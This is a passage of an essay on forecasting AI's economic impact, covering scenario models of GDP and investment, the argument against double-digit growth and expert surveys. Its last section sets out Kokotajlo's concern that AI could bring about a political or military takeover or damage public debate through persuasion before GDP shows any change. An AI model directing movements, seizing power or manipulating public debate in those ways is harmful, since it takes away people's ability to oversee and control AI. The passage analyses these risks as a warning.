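where m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, d is how much of that work people actually do with AI, and a is the gain each time they use it, in logarithms. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 per cent by 2030. GDP rises by more than that, because machines take over work and firms install more of them.

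| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
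| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model multiplies capability by adoption, so the two matter equally. If AI could do half of all tasks but people used it for only a fifth of that work, it would do 10 per cent of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario. Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even AI capable of amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

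All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, that AI could do 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. AI's share of all work has to rise to 30 per cent within three and a half years in the extreme scenario, and to 4 per cent in the modest one. Almost all of the difference in GDP appears after 2027, so until then no one could tell from GDP alone whether the effect was modest or the start of an extreme one.

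Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of the economists who built the model, said the scenarios were "not predetermined". The team also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do and how widely people would use it. When the team put the answers into the model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public opinion and doesn't make that scenario more likely.

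Growth reaches 15 per cent in the extreme scenario, with almost none of it coming from faster research. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, because physical work still limits research and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model leaves out some of the feedback from AI research to better AI, and Korinek and colleagues consider its research effects a lower bound. But the model assumes the AI capabilities behind this growth, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme case as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves.

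### The case against double-digit growth

In September 2026, the month those scenarios appeared, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 per cent a year was "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising explosively, and they accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. But they consider 4 to 5 per cent, about twice the usual rate, a more reasonable baseline.

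Moll and Imas recommend thinking first about how rich people will be, and only then about growth rates. A country has to grow by 4.7 per cent a year to become twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent a year, it would become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that many AI researchers predict such rates because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

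In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, without shifting to scarce materials, personal services or messy jobs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

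If each of the five conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance, all five would be met only 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent each, the figure would be 17 per cent, which is too high to call "extremely unlikely". The conditions probably aren't independent, since AI that transformed research would also give firms more reason to adopt it and invest. The fifth condition may also be unnecessary, at least for a few years of fast growth, because the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent without explosive growth in the stock of ideas.

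The two positions differ more over the speed of adoption and investment than over weak links, which Korinek and colleagues include. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock starts at 3.5 years of GDP and ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Firms would have to install nearly all of this extra capital, worth about two years of GDP, in three and a half years. That is more than half of GDP every year, about three times current private fixed investment in the United States. The substantial scenario requires about 14 per cent of GDP a year, and the modest one about 2 per cent, close to the AI capex forecast for 2026.

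Foreign investors could supply some of this money, and cheaper chips would reduce the amount needed, though the model doesn't separate chips from other capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. When they made capital harder to obtain, GDP in the extreme scenario was 21 per cent above the no-AI path instead of 32 per cent. Even this smaller gain would require extra investment of about a third of GDP each year. Moll and Imas therefore have the stronger case on this point, at least for growth as early as 2030.

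Their case is weaker for the late 2030s, when firms will have had much more time to build. Potlogea and Ho, whose simulations produced growth above 20 per cent with 30 per cent of tasks automated, also warn against the opposite mistake of adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal, which may only force the model to give the expected answer.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet doesn't quite test their claim that growth will stay below double digits, because growth of 12 per cent in 2032 would disprove the claim without losing them the bet.

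### What experts expect

Few experts forecast anything like the extreme scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for GDP to grow 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in typical medium-term official and private forecasts.

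The economists expected AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues also asked them to forecast growth if progress were rapid, with AI surpassing all freelance programmers and customer service agents, finishing years of research in months or days, and running robots that could help in any home or factory. Even then, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent.

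The extreme scenario assumes less capable AI than this and no advances in robotics, yet its growth rate is more than four times as high. Some of the difference comes from timing, because 15.4 per cent is the growth of one exceptional year, while the survey covered horizons as distant as 2050. But most of it reflects different beliefs about how capability turns into output.

The experts surveyed also disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how fast AI would improve. Tom Cunningham, however, had argued in 2025 that the pace of progress was the main source of disagreement. If the survey is right, even a perfect forecast of when AI will reach a given capability would leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

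The economists gave reasons such as slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies. That record is a good guide if AI resembles electricity or computers, but of little use if AI replaces most human work. The economists' answers also varied much more for the rapid scenario than for the future they expected.

### When GDP moves too late

For some purposes, GDP is the wrong thing to forecast. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this point could easily come before growth accelerates.

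An AI system could be powerful even if it were too expensive to add much to GDP. For example, a system that cost $1 million a day to run might be enough to direct a political movement. A political or military takeover might also be faster than the spread of new technology through the economy. Governments could keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market. AI-driven persuasion could also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to control the technology.

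Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world economic growth didn't pick up noticeably until around 1850. A forecaster in 1700 who watched GDP for signs of a great change would have missed one that had already happened.

The precedent shows that power can shift long before output does, but one case can't show how often that happens, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily. He also accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. His argument requires only that the two be weakly linked, as they would be in the future Moll and Imas expect, with an explosion in capabilities but no double-digit growth.
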